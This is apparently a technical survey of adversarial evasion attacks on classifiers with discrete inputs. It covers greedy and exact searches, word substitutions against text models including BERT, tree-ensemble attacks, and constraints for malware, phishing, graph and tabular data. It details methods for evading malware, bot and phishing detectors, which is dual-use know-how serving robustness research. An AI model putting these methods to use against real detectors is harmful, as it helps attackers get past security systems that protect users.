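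Greedy search comes with a guarantee if changes have diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong class that an attacker can reach by changing any of the features in the set $S$. The function is submodular if, whenever $X$ is contained in $Y$ and $i$ is a feature outside $Y$,

$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \ \ge\ f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y).$$

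In other words, a feature never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The three-feature example breaks this rule, because the third feature adds 0 to the empty set and 3 to the set that contains the second.

The guarantee also needs $f$ to be monotone, which means that permitting more changes never lowers it. That holds by definition here, since the attacker may leave any feature in $S$ as it was. If both conditions hold, greedy search with $k$ changes achieves at least

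$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the largest possible gain. To see why, compare the current set with the best set of $k$ changes. With diminishing returns, the separate gains of those $k$ changes must add up to at least the remaining gap. At least one of them therefore closes a $k$th of the gap, and the greedy choice does no worse. The formula gives 75% for two changes and 65% for ten, and it approaches $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, as $k$ grows. In the example, greedy search reached 2 out of 3, or 67%, which is below the limit for two changes. If the 3 in the formula were 300, it would reach less than 1%.

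Achieving 63% of the best possible gain may not be enough to fool a classifier. If the score must rise by 3 and the best attack raises it by exactly 3, a greedy attack could stop at 1.9. The guarantee is arguably more useful to a defender, because if greedy search raises a submodular score by 1.5, no attack with the same number of changes can raise it by more than about 2.4.

Computing $f(S)$ can require searching over combinations of replacements, because the best replacement for one word may depend on the replacements for others. Ten words with 15 candidates each have about 577 billion combinations. Most practical greedy attacks keep their earlier replacements and choose only the next one, so in general the guarantee doesn't cover them, even if $f$ is submodular.

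### Which networks have diminishing returns?

Lei and colleagues state the property for two kinds of simplified text classifier. One is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words, keeps each filter's highest response in the text, and adds up these maxima with fixed weights. The theorem assumes that the windows don't overlap, that the final weights aren't negative, and that no permitted replacement lowers any filter's response. A maximum has diminishing returns. For example, a new response of 5 raises a maximum of 3 by 2, but a maximum of 4 by only 1.

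This argument works when each window holds a single word. If windows are longer and the attacker changes words individually, the stated conditions aren't enough. For example, a filter that covers two words and responds with $\max(0, x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ meets all the conditions, but it is the part of the three-feature example that breaks the rule. The convolutional network that Lei and colleagues attack in their experiments uses three-word windows.

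The other classifier is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal state. The theorem covers networks whose state is a single number,

$$h_t = \phi(w h_{t-1} + m \cdot v_{t-1} + b),$$

where $v_{t-1}$ is a word's embedding. The weight $w$ and the final output weight must be positive, and the function $\phi$ must rise ever more slowly. Each earlier change then leaves less room for later ones.

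Networks in use today don't meet these conditions. Even the recurrent network in Lei and colleagues' experiments has 512 hidden units instead of one. The common choice $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$ bends the wrong way, since it is flat and then rises. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply quantities computed from different words, so one word can switch on the effect of another. Greedy search may still work well on all these models, but that has to be shown by experiment.

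### Greedy search in practice

In their experiments, Lei and colleagues use a gradient-guided search that partly allows for interactions. It picks the five words whose embeddings have the largest gradients and tests combinations of replacements for all five together. With 15 candidates per word, plus the original, that is up to about a million combinations per round. They compared it with a greedy search that tests single replacements and with an attack that relies on the gradient estimate alone. When each attack could change up to 20% of the words, it fooled the convolutional network on these shares of texts:

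| Data | Greedy, tested | Gradient only | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

The guided search also took about a quarter of the tested greedy search's time. But some of its lead may come from an unusual setting. Even when classifying, the network used dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network, so its scores varied from run to run. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise could hide the effect of one word but not that of five.

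The changes an attack is allowed to make can matter as much as how it searches for them. On Yelp reviews, replacing up to 10% of the words fooled a recurrent network only about 5% of the time. When the attack first paraphrased up to 60% of the sentences, the success rate rose to almost 60%.

An attacker without access to gradients can still test changes by running the model. Greedy Attack, from Yang, Chen and colleagues' *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, first blanks out each word in turn and ranks the positions by how much this raises the chance of a wrong answer. It then goes through the top $k$ positions one at a time, trying every candidate word and keeping the best. For a text of $d$ words and $c$ candidates per position, this takes about $d + kc$ model runs. Ranking the positions only once keeps the number of runs manageable, but two words that matter only together can rank near the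 bottom.

On a film-review classifier, the Greedy Attack needed to change 2.1 words on average to succeed. An attack that used gradients to choose and replace words needed to change 9.2, and one that only blanked out words needed 18.2. The majority vote of human judges was correct for 84.4% of the reviews changed by the Greedy Attack, compared with 89.0% of the originals. The attack chose candidate replacements from words with similar embeddings, which can include opposites because opposites often appear in similar contexts. One published example changes a "fantastic" cast to an "unconvincing" one, which gives a reader real reason to think the review is less favourable.

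Against a news classifier that reads individual characters, changing five characters was enough to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing.

The Gumbel Attack uses a network that proposes changes for any text. Training this network normally requires the target's gradient, but the first version of *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* describes how to train it only on the results of single-word tests on a sample of texts. The Gumbel Attack's changes also transferred well to other film-review classifiers, including one with a different architecture. The Greedy Attack's changes lost some of their effect, probably because they are fitted more closely to one model's scores for one text.

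### Searching for the cheapest attack

Greedy search can't rule out a lower-cost attack. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees*, by Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, addresses this by representing the possible attacks as a graph. Each node is a valid input, and each arrow is a permitted change with a cost. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost path from the original input to a misclassified one. HotFlip's beam search explores the same kind of graph.

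One method uses A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, to search a graph of inputs. For each input it has reached, A\* adds the length of the path so far to a lower bound on the length remaining. It then continues from the input with the smallest total. When that input is misclassified, every alternative has a total at least as high, so the graph contains no shorter path to a misclassified input.

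The lower bound is easy to compute for a linear model. For L1 distance, it is the required rise in the score divided by the largest absolute weight. If the score must rise by 3 and the largest absolute weight is 0.8, the distance must be at least 3.75. Replacing one category with another adds 2 to the distance, so the attacker needs at least two replacements. Such bounds also exist for neural networks but take much more computation.

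Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a linear detector of Twitter bots that was 88% accurate. They divided each numerical feature, such as the number of replies, into 20 ranges, and a single change moved a feature up or down by one range. For the 41 test accounts that the detector had classified as bots, the smallest successful attack took 2.2 changes on average, or 3.9 when the detector had to be at least 75% confident that the account was human.

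Measured in the L1 norm, the smallest valid changes that fooled the detector were up to 26 times as large as the smallest continuous changes that would fool it. A robustness score based on continuous changes can therefore make a detector with discrete inputs look much weaker than it is.

A\* examined up to 32 times fewer inputs than a search without lower bounds. Multiplying the lower bound by 5 made the search about a thousand times faster, while guaranteeing a result that costs at most five times the minimum. This faster search still found the minimum-cost attack on every account. Hill climbing, a greedy search that keeps only the best input at each step, did too, except that its results at 75% confidence sometimes cost up to 1.2 times the minimum. Greedy search is well suited to a linear detector because the effects of different features add up. The exact search was still needed to show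 how close the greedy results were to the minimum.

In a second experiment, hill climbing worked without gradients on a non-linear classifier. The classifier uses encrypted traffic to predict whether someone is visiting one of a set of monitored websites, so the attacker here is a user who wants privacy. The search added dummy packets wherever they most reduced the classifier's confidence. It succeeded on all 577 test recordings with an average of 12 packets and a maximum of 52, while existing defences added up to 3,000. The hill-climbing figures are upper limits on the number of packets needed, because the search may have missed solutions that use fewer.

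### Balancing known and untried features

Bao, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2023), treat the choice of features as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide a limited number of plays between the best machine so far and others that might be better. In their attack, FEAT, each feature corresponds to a machine, and the reward is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, plus 1.

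FEAT first ranks the features by gradient and tests only the top $L$. It then repeatedly changes the feature with the highest value of

$$\bar{\mu}_l + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_l^2 \log t}{n_l}} + \frac{\log t}{n_l},$$

where $\bar{\mu}_l$ and $\bar{\delta}_l^2$ are the mean and variance of the payouts from feature $l$, $n_l$ is how often the attack has tried it, and $t$ counts the steps. The first term favours features that have worked well, and the other two favour features with few trials or variable payouts. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to exploration. After a set number of steps, FEAT recomputes the gradient ranking and starts again.

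Bao and colleagues compared it with a thorough greedy search that reconsiders combinations of earlier changes at every step. The number of these combinations doubles with each change, from 64 after six changes to 16,384 after fourteen. They also tested FEAT-B, a version that picks its candidates at random and needs no gradient. The table gives each attack's success rate and its average number of model runs:

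| Data | Changes allowed | Thorough greedy | FEAT-B | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 6 | 97%, 24,000 | 90%, 2,057 | 97%, 887 |
| Intrusion records | 5 | 80%, 37,000 | 74%, 2,500 | 92%, 111 |
| Windows programs | 14 | 88%, 213,256 | 87%, 9,959 | 91%, 5,923 |
| Health records | 6 | 84%, 58,000 | 94%, 7,108 | 94%, 20 |

FEAT needed far fewer runs than the thorough search on every dataset. Much of this saving comes from the gradient ranking, because FEAT-B, which works without gradients, needed more runs on all four datasets, and its success rate was 18 points lower on the intrusion records. But FEAT-B still needed only about 5% to 12% as many runs as the thorough search, so an attacker can save a lot of work without gradients.

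The attacks had a time limit of 1,000 seconds per input but no common limit on model runs. The reported number of runs is an average over successful attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on easy inputs can look efficient. TextBugger, an attack designed for text, averaged 23 runs on the Yelp reviews but succeeded on only 64% of them. Comparing success rates at the same number of runs would be fairer.

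FEAT's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. It compares the features the attack tries with the single feature that has the best average reward, not with the best combination. It also assumes stable rewards, but a feature's reward can shift as the attack changes other features. Bao and colleagues argue that restarting often keeps the shift small, but acknowledge that they have no proof. In the three-feature example, adding the second feature raises the third's contribution from 0 to 3, and the gradient ranking may exclude both from the start.

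### Decision trees

A decision tree compares individual features with thresholds, one after another, and outputs the number stored at the leaf it reaches. A small change to a feature usually leads to the same leaf, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the output jumps at the thresholds. Models that add up many trees are common for tabular data, and attacks on them have to use the trees' structure instead of a gradient.

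The three-feature example can be written as two trees. One outputs 2 if the first feature is present and 0 otherwise. The other outputs 3 if the second and third are both present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker needs a total of at least 2.5.

Kantchelian and colleagues translate this kind of problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be 1 if the corresponding feature is present. Each leaf also gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. Let $a$ stand for the leaf worth 2 and $c$ for the leaf worth 3, and let $b$ stand for the leaf where the second feature is present but the third isn't. The program is then

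$$\min\ p_1 + p_2 + p_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a = p_1,\quad b + c = p_2,\quad c \le p_3 \le 1 - b,\quad 2a + 3c \ge 2.5.$$

The objective counts the flips, and the constraints keep the leaves consistent with the features. With two more variables, for the leaves reached when the first or second feature is absent, each tree's leaf variables add up to 1. A solver first drops the whole-number requirement. The fractional solution with the smallest total adds the first feature fully and a sixth of each of the others, for a total of 1.33. A valid attack uses a whole number of flips, so it needs at least two. Adding the second and third features takes two flips and scores 3, so it is optimal.

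The same method can minimise the L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity distance. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses it as the strongest white-box attack on trees and notes that it can minimise any linear objective. On handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues found that boosted trees and random forests, both tree ensembles, were consistently the easiest models to fool, ahead of linear classifiers and a neural network. Trees are extremely non-linear, so this result is further evidence that a model doesn't have to be nearly linear to be vulnerable.

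Exact attacks can take very long on large ensembles, and *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that attack tools set a time limit for this reason. Kantchelian and colleagues also offer a faster, approximate method, which computes how changing a single feature affects the output and improves the attack one feature at a time.

The LT-Attack from *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) works in the opposite direction, starting from an input that already fools the model and moving closer to the original. At each step, it considers inputs that reach a different leaf in just one tree, and stops when none of them is a closer adversarial example. In the three-feature example, such a search could start with all three features present and a score of 5. Removing the first leaves a score of 3, which is still enough, while removing either of the others leaves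 only 2. The search ends with the pair that greedy addition missed. On larger ensembles, it can still stop too early because a closer adversarial example may require different leaves in several trees at once.

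## Which changes are possible in real data?

The attacks on decision trees look for the closest vector that fools a model, but that vector may not correspond to any real object. For example, a loan application might list a mortgage debt, a credit-card debt and their total. An attack that lowers only the total keeps every entry within its permitted range, but the total no longer equals the sum of the two debts.

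*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* sorts such rules into three kinds. Some features, such as a date of birth, can't change. Others must keep a format, such as a whole number or exactly one active category per field. Others depend on each other, as the debts do.

A change can also obey every rule and still be too large. Changing an applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field, but it gives the lender a good reason to refuse the loan, so a model that then refuses hasn't made a mistake. Pasting one harmless paragraph into an email, on the other hand, may flip dozens of entries in its bag of words. The number of flips can therefore be a misleading measure of a change's size. Of the 53 studies in the review, 23 focus on whether a changed record is feasible, and only one focuses on whether it would look plausible to a person.

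### From the vector to the object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this gap formally. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$, such as a document or an app, into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. An attack in feature space looks for a change $\delta$ to the vector:

$$\min_{\delta}\ f_t(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to } \delta \models \Omega.$$

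Here $f_t$ is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class $t$, so the attack succeeds when $f_t$ is negative. $\Omega$ is a set of rules about vectors, such as "features may appear but not disappear", and the symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". An attack in problem space looks instead for a sequence of edits $T$ to the object itself:

$$\min_{T}\ f_t(\varphi(T(z))) \quad \text{subject to } T(z) \models \Gamma.$$

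$\Gamma$ contains four kinds of constraint:

1. The attacker can use only the available edits, for example additions but not removals.
2. The edited object must keep its function or meaning. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this as passing a chosen set of tests.
3. The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it, which usually takes human judges to check.
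4. The attack must survive any cleaning that happens before the model reads the object, such as noise filtering or the removal of unused code.

For malware, the first two constraints mean that an attacker may only add features and must keep the program working. Grosse and colleagues' additions to the manifest meet both. But Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a cleaning step could find permissions that an app declares but never uses, so these additions may not meet the fourth constraint.

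An attacker can set almost any pixel of an image directly. For software, no formula turns a vector back into a program, and the mapping has no gradient to follow. The attacker has to edit the object and see which vector results, and this vector often contains changes that the attacker didn't want. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta,$$

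where $\delta^*$ is the change that the feature-space attack asked for.

Suppose a linear classifier will call a film review positive if its score rises by 0.7, and the absent word "orchestra" has a weight of 0.9. Flipping that one feature would be enough, but in a real review the word has to appear in a sentence. If the review already contains "the", "is" and "an", adding "The music is by an orchestra" also adds "music", with a weight of −0.2, and "by", with a weight of −0.1. The score then rises by only 0.6, and the attack fails.

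Side effects can also help an attacker, unless $\delta^*$ is already the strongest change that $\Omega$ permits, in which case the real object can at best match it. The same addition can have different side effects in different objects, so an attacker can't work them out once and reuse the result.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results. First, a problem-space attack is possible only if a feature-space attack is possible under $\Omega$. If a defender shows that the model misclassifies no permitted vector, that rules out every real attack, provided that $\Omega$ covers everything a real attacker can do. A limit of 20 flips doesn't meet this condition if adding 200 features is just as easy. Second, a problem-space attack is guaranteed to exist if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can produce every permitted vector exactly, without side effects. If the attacker can change only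 some features this precisely, they can restrict the search to those.

An attack's results also depend on when it applies its constraints. Suppose a score must rise by 1, three absent features would add 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the first two can't appear together. An attacker who ignores the rule adds the first two and gains 1.5. Removing the second afterwards to satisfy the rule leaves a gain of only 0.8. An attacker who applies the rule during the search adds the first and third and succeeds with 1.2. A test without constraints therefore counts attacks that nobody could carry out, and a test that repairs its vectors only after the search can miss attacks that would work, making the model look safer than it is.

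### Replacing words without changing the meaning

In text, attackers are usually allowed to replace a word only with a near-synonym. TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), follows this rule. Human judges labelled the original and altered versions of 100 film reviews and 100 sentence pairs from a test of reasoning. Their labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. Where the labels differed, a model that changes its answer may be right.

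*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), by Morris and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. A successful attack must fool the model and satisfy linguistic constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original text, and whether a reader would find the text suspicious. In surveys, people found that altered texts often changed the original meaning and often looked suspicious.

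TextFooler applied its constraints at each step of the search, but its automatic checks accepted replacements that people would reject. A program can't measure meaning directly, so it has to use a substitute, such as the similarity of two embeddings, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. If the cut-off is too loose, the attack's success rate includes texts whose meaning has changed and is therefore too high.

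Morris and colleagues therefore built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints to match human judgement. They found that an attack can still produce successful, valid examples under these constraints. Adversarial training on TextFooler's examples lowered a model's accuracy, but training on TFAdjusted's examples didn't. One likely reason is that if an attack changes a text's meaning, the text's original label may be wrong.

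People also struggle to meet the meaning constraint. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports an experiment in which people wrote adversarial versions of film reviews under strict validity rules, and other people judged the results. Only 58% of the human-written versions that flipped the model's label still expressed the intended sentiment. Examples from four automatic attacks, including TextFooler, were about as natural and grammatical as the human ones.

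The distinction between vectors and real text also matters in training. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026), training with paraphrases gave somewhat better results than training with perturbed embeddings, which need not match any text.

### Plausible combinations of features in graphs

Graph data contain links between records. In a citation network, for example, each node can be a paper, with links to other papers and a binary vector showing which words it contains. Nettack, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), changes both features and links. It limits the number of changes, but an added word could still look out of place, so it also restricts which words can be added.

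Ideally, Nettack would check how likely the whole new feature vector is, but computing this is intractable for many correlated binary features. It uses a simpler test based on which features occur together. Imagine a second graph in which each node is a feature, with a link between two features if some node in the original data has both. Let $S_u$ be the original features of node $u$, let $d_j$ be the number of features linked to feature $j$, and let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if features $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Nettack may add feature $i$ if

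$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma.$$

The left side is the probability of arriving at feature $i$ by starting at a random original feature and following one random link.

Suppose a paper contains only "gradient", which is linked to 20 other words, and "the", which is linked to 1,000. The word "backpropagation" has appeared with both, so its probability is half of (1/20 + 1/1,000), or 0.0255. "Sonnet" has appeared only with "the", so its probability is 0.0005. With $\sigma = 0.01$, Nettack may add "backpropagation" but not "sonnet". Without the division by $d_j$, a common word like "the" would make almost any addition look plausible.

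Nettack's test compares each new feature only with the original ones, so the attack can still add two words that have never appeared together. The test also allows every removal, because removing a word can't create a new combination, but a removal can still change the text's meaning.

According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), Nettack searches only among changes that pass the feature test and a similar test for the number of links per node. But both tests check only vectors and links, and nobody has to write a paper that contains the chosen words. Researchers still use Nettack as a standard attack, for instance in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

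### One budget for numbers and categories

In a table with both numbers and categories, a single distance budget limits the two kinds of feature very differently. Replacing one category with another in a one-hot vector, like swapping a token, always has an L2 size of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), whether the categories are neighbouring regions or opposite ends of a country. Changing a numerical feature by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of only 0.01.

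He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that a budget must then either rule out most category changes or allow very large numerical ones. One of their datasets, a census table, has four numerical features. If these run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1 allows no change to a one-hot category but lets all four numbers move by half their range at once. A budget of 1.5 allows one category change, or lets all four numbers move by three quarters of their range. This imbalance may help explain why most gradient attacks in *TabAttackBench* rarely changed a category.

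Storing each category as a code number doesn't solve the problem, because a change from code 1 to code 2 would have size 1 and a change from code 1 to code 7 would have size 6, even if the numbering is arbitrary.

A distance budget doesn't keep records realistic either. When He and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on a phishing dataset with 57 numerical and 29 categorical features, the attacks fooled three models on 80.6% to 99.8% of the inputs, but every altered record was an outlier by their measure. The measure uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short vector and reconstructs the record from it. A record counts as an outlier if its vector lies unusually far from those of the training data. On electricity data, where seven of the eight features are numerical, the same attacks produced no outliers.

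FGSM and PGD round categories only after the search. The attack by He and colleagues changes the autoencoder's short vector for a record and reconstructs the record at every step, so the search is limited to records that the autoencoder can produce. Against a simple neural network on the phishing data, it succeeded on 98.0% of the inputs, and 17.8% of the records it produced were outliers. The autoencoder that produces these records is also used to identify outliers, which favours this attack over the others.

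The attack also needs an accurate autoencoder. On a credit dataset with only 1,000 records, the autoencoder reconstructed about 74% of the categories correctly, and the attack succeeded on no more than 13.4% of the inputs.

### Enforcing the rules at every step

Constrained adaptive projected gradient descent, or CAPGD, builds the rules of the data into PGD. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe how it works. CAPGD turns each rule $\omega_i$ into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys the rule. For example, "the loan may not exceed 40% of income" can become $\max(0,\ \text{loan} - 0.4 \times \text{income})$. The attack subtracts the penalties from the loss, so that breaking a rule makes a change less attractive:

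$$L^* = L - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i).$$

Each step then follows the gradient of $L^*$, projects the record back into the distance budget and applies a repair operator $R_\Omega$:

$$x^{t+1} = R_\Omega\left(\Pi\left(x^t + \eta^t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L^*)\right)\right).$$

Here $\eta^t$ is a step size that adapts to the attack's progress, not a side effect.

Suppose the applicant owes 100,000 on a mortgage and 50,000 on credit cards. A gradient step might raise the mortgage to 105,000 and lower the total from 150,000 to 145,000. The repair then sets the total to 155,000, so the total rises even though the step lowered it. CAPGD repairs the record at every step, so it computes the next gradient from the repaired values and can adjust for the change. If the repair came only at the end, it could undo the attack.

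The constrained adaptive attack, or CAA, runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients. MOEVA optimises for three goals at once: making the model answer wrongly, keeping the change small and keeping the record within the rules.

Djilani and colleagues used both attacks on two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These are transformers that researchers have trained in advance on artificial tables. Given a set of labelled records, they can classify new ones without further training. The table shows the percentage of records from the attacked class that each model classified correctly with no attack, under CAPGD and under CAA. For comparison, it includes STG, another neural network for tables, and XGBoost, a tree ensemble without a usable gradient:

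| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7, 22.4, 9.0 | 97.1, 47.6, 25.2 | 70.7, 49.2, 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6, 18.5, 10.2 | 96.7, 82.9, 20.2 | 75.5, 38.2, 30.5 |
| STG | 66.0, 56.1, 52.6 | 93.3, 71.5, 56.9 | 77.6, 64.2, 63.6 |
| XGBoost | 67.9, –, 10.3 | 97.4, –, 16.3 | 80.4, –, 35.7 |

Both foundation models were much easier to fool than STG and about as easy to fool as XGBoost. Testing with a gradient attack alone can make a model look more robust than it is. Under the gradient attack CAPGD, TabICL still caught 82.9% of the phishing addresses, but under CAA only 20.2%. Even 20.2% may be too high, because the table uses 100 rounds of MOEVA, and going from 50 rounds to 200 more than halved both foundation models' accuracy on this dataset.

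Raising the distance budget from 0.5 to 1 made little difference on the credit and phishing data, which suggests that distance wasn't limiting the attack there. An attacker may not need access to the foundation model. Credit records altered to fool VIME, another neural network, cut TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, slightly lower than attacking TabICL directly did.

These tests show how attacks perform under rules that link columns, but they provide little evidence about very sparse inputs. The largest of the three datasets has 186 features. TabPFNv2 and TabICL can handle at most 500 features, so Djilani and colleagues had to leave out a malware dataset with 24,222.

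### Repairing the records afterwards

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, a tool that tests models with several attacks and accounts for whether the altered records are valid. They tried it on a tree ensemble that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. On 1,000 records, HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's predictions, changed 81.8% of them, but it put values as high as 247,739 into entries that can only be 0 or 1.

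In the constrained version, AURORA rounds whole-number features and keeps only the largest entry in each category, which lowers the share of changed predictions to 42.9%. The paper's account of the results makes clear that this repair happened only after the attack had finished, although its description of the tool refers to enforcing rules while constructing the examples. The 42.9% therefore includes only attacks that still worked after the repair and doesn't measure how many a search for valid records could have found.

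A2PM, an attack for which Silva and colleagues defined the categories and numerical ranges in advance, changed 89.2% of the predictions. Realistic attacks on this model can therefore succeed far more often than 42.9% of the time. The comparison with HopSkipJump doesn't isolate the effect of when the rules are applied, because the two attacks also differ in other ways.

AURORA also gives less weight to successes that lie far from the original records. It sets a threshold $H$ of 2 for each categorical feature plus the size of each numerical feature's median, here about 4.03. If the distance $D$ is more than twice the threshold, the weight is

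$$\frac{H}{20\,(D - 1.5H)}.$$

The unconstrained HopSkipJump records had a distance of 147.22, which gives a weight of about 0.0014 and reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%.

This adjustment removes impossible successes from the count, but it can't show what a valid attack would have achieved. In the worst-case evaluation, the model scored 73 out of 100 for robustness when AURORA used only unconstrained attacks, and 13 when it used A2PM and the constrained versions. The unconstrained attacks made the model look robust because AURORA discounted nearly all of their successes. Silva and colleagues warn users about this and propose, as future work, enforcing validity at every step.

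### Putting a price on each change

Some changes are possible but slow. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost to each change in a dataset of 11,055 websites. Each site has 30 features, each with a value of −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate), and the attacker may only move features towards legitimate. For features of the site's surface, such as its links, a step of 1 has a cost of one unit, which represents a change that takes up to a day. For features of its infrastructure, such as the age of its domain, the same step has a cost of four units, which represents a change that takes several weeks.

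An exact search finds the lowest-cost attack. It works like A\* without the lower bound on the remaining cost. It applies the costs and the ban on backward moves throughout, so the result is the minimum under these rules.

The four classifiers were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate on unaltered sites. On a sample of 300 phishing sites that all four had caught, evading each classifier took a median effort of 2 units. Two units are enough to move one surface feature from −1 to 1, or two surface features by one step each. Three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the edits, depending on the classifier.

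Using fewer features didn't necessarily help. Allagan and colleagues tried a set of eight that relied more on infrastructure but included the status of the site's security certificate, which they count as a surface feature. The median cost was still 2, and nearly all the lowest-cost attacks began by changing the certificate status. When they also barred attacks from making infrastructure features look fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of the sites had no successful attack against the three tree-based classifiers, but every site still had one against logistic regression.

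Allagan and colleagues conclude that the available low-cost changes limit robustness more than the choice of classifier does. They prove that if a certain share of sites can evade every classifier considered with a single change of the lowest cost, then for each classifier at least that share has a minimum evasion cost no higher than the cost of that change. The proof doesn't show that every accurate classifier must have this weakness, so the evidence for the broader claim is the agreement among the four classifiers they tested.

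The median of 2 also depends on how heavily the researchers chose to count each type of change. Counting surface changes twice as heavily doubled the median to 4 for the one classifier on which they tried it. The dataset is old and lacks many signals that current detectors use.

Allagan and colleagues argue that real attackers could only do better, because they have options that the study excludes. But the study only involved editing vectors, not building websites. If changing one feature of a real site forces a change in another, the side effects could make the attack harder or even impossible.

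## Does perturbing embeddings make a model robust to changed words?

Searching for damaging word changes at every step of adversarial training is slow. Perturbing embeddings is faster, because a single gradient gives the directions in which to move all of a text's embeddings at once. Models trained this way often do better on ordinary text. They also tend to be more robust to changed words, but the improvement ranges from negligible to large, and the training can make language models much less useful.

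### One step along the gradient

Miyato and colleagues trained an LSTM to classify texts. For each labelled text, their method has four steps:

1. Look up the embedding of every word and normalise it.
2. Join the embeddings into one long vector $s$ and compute $g$, the gradient of $\log p(y \mid s)$, where $y$ is the correct label.
3. Compute the perturbation $r = -\varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, which has length $\varepsilon$ and points in the direction that lowers the probability of $y$ fastest.
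4. Add the loss on $s + r$ to the ordinary loss, and update the model to reduce the sum.

The normalisation subtracts the average embedding and divides by the standard deviation, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training texts. Without it, the model could make its embeddings ten times as long and the weights applied to them a tenth as large. Its predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ would have a tenth of the effect.

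All the words in a text share one perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Suppose a text has two words with two-dimensional embeddings, and the loss gradients are (3, 0) for the first and (0, 4) for the second. The combined gradient has length 5, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ the words move by (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), whereas FGSM would move both the same distance.

### Training without labels

Virtual adversarial training replaces the correct label with the model's own prediction, so it can also use unlabelled texts. It looks for the perturbation that changes this prediction most, then trains the model to change it less. The loss is

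$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s)\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid s + r)\,\big],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The gradient of this loss is zero at the original text, because the two predictions are identical there and the divergence is at its minimum. Miyato and colleagues therefore first add a tiny random vector, compute the gradient at that point and scale it to length $\varepsilon$. This training also makes the model's wrong answers on unlabelled reviews more stable, so it relies on the labelled examples to keep the predictions accurate.

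They tested both methods on IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 25,000 for testing and 50,000 without labels. All the models started from a language model pretrained on the same reviews:

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |

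A model trained with virtual adversarial training classified about 370 more test reviews correctly than the baseline. Training with random noise instead gave about 40% of this improvement on the same reviews, so choosing the direction of the perturbation accounts for the rest. Random noise is weak because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. An average review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, so its embedding has about 61,000 dimensions. Under a linear approximation of the loss, a random perturbation typically changes the loss by about 1/250 as much as an adversarial one of the same length.

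On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of much shorter review snippets, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on nearly 8 million unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones. Adding the ordinary adversarial loss brought the error down to 16.6%.

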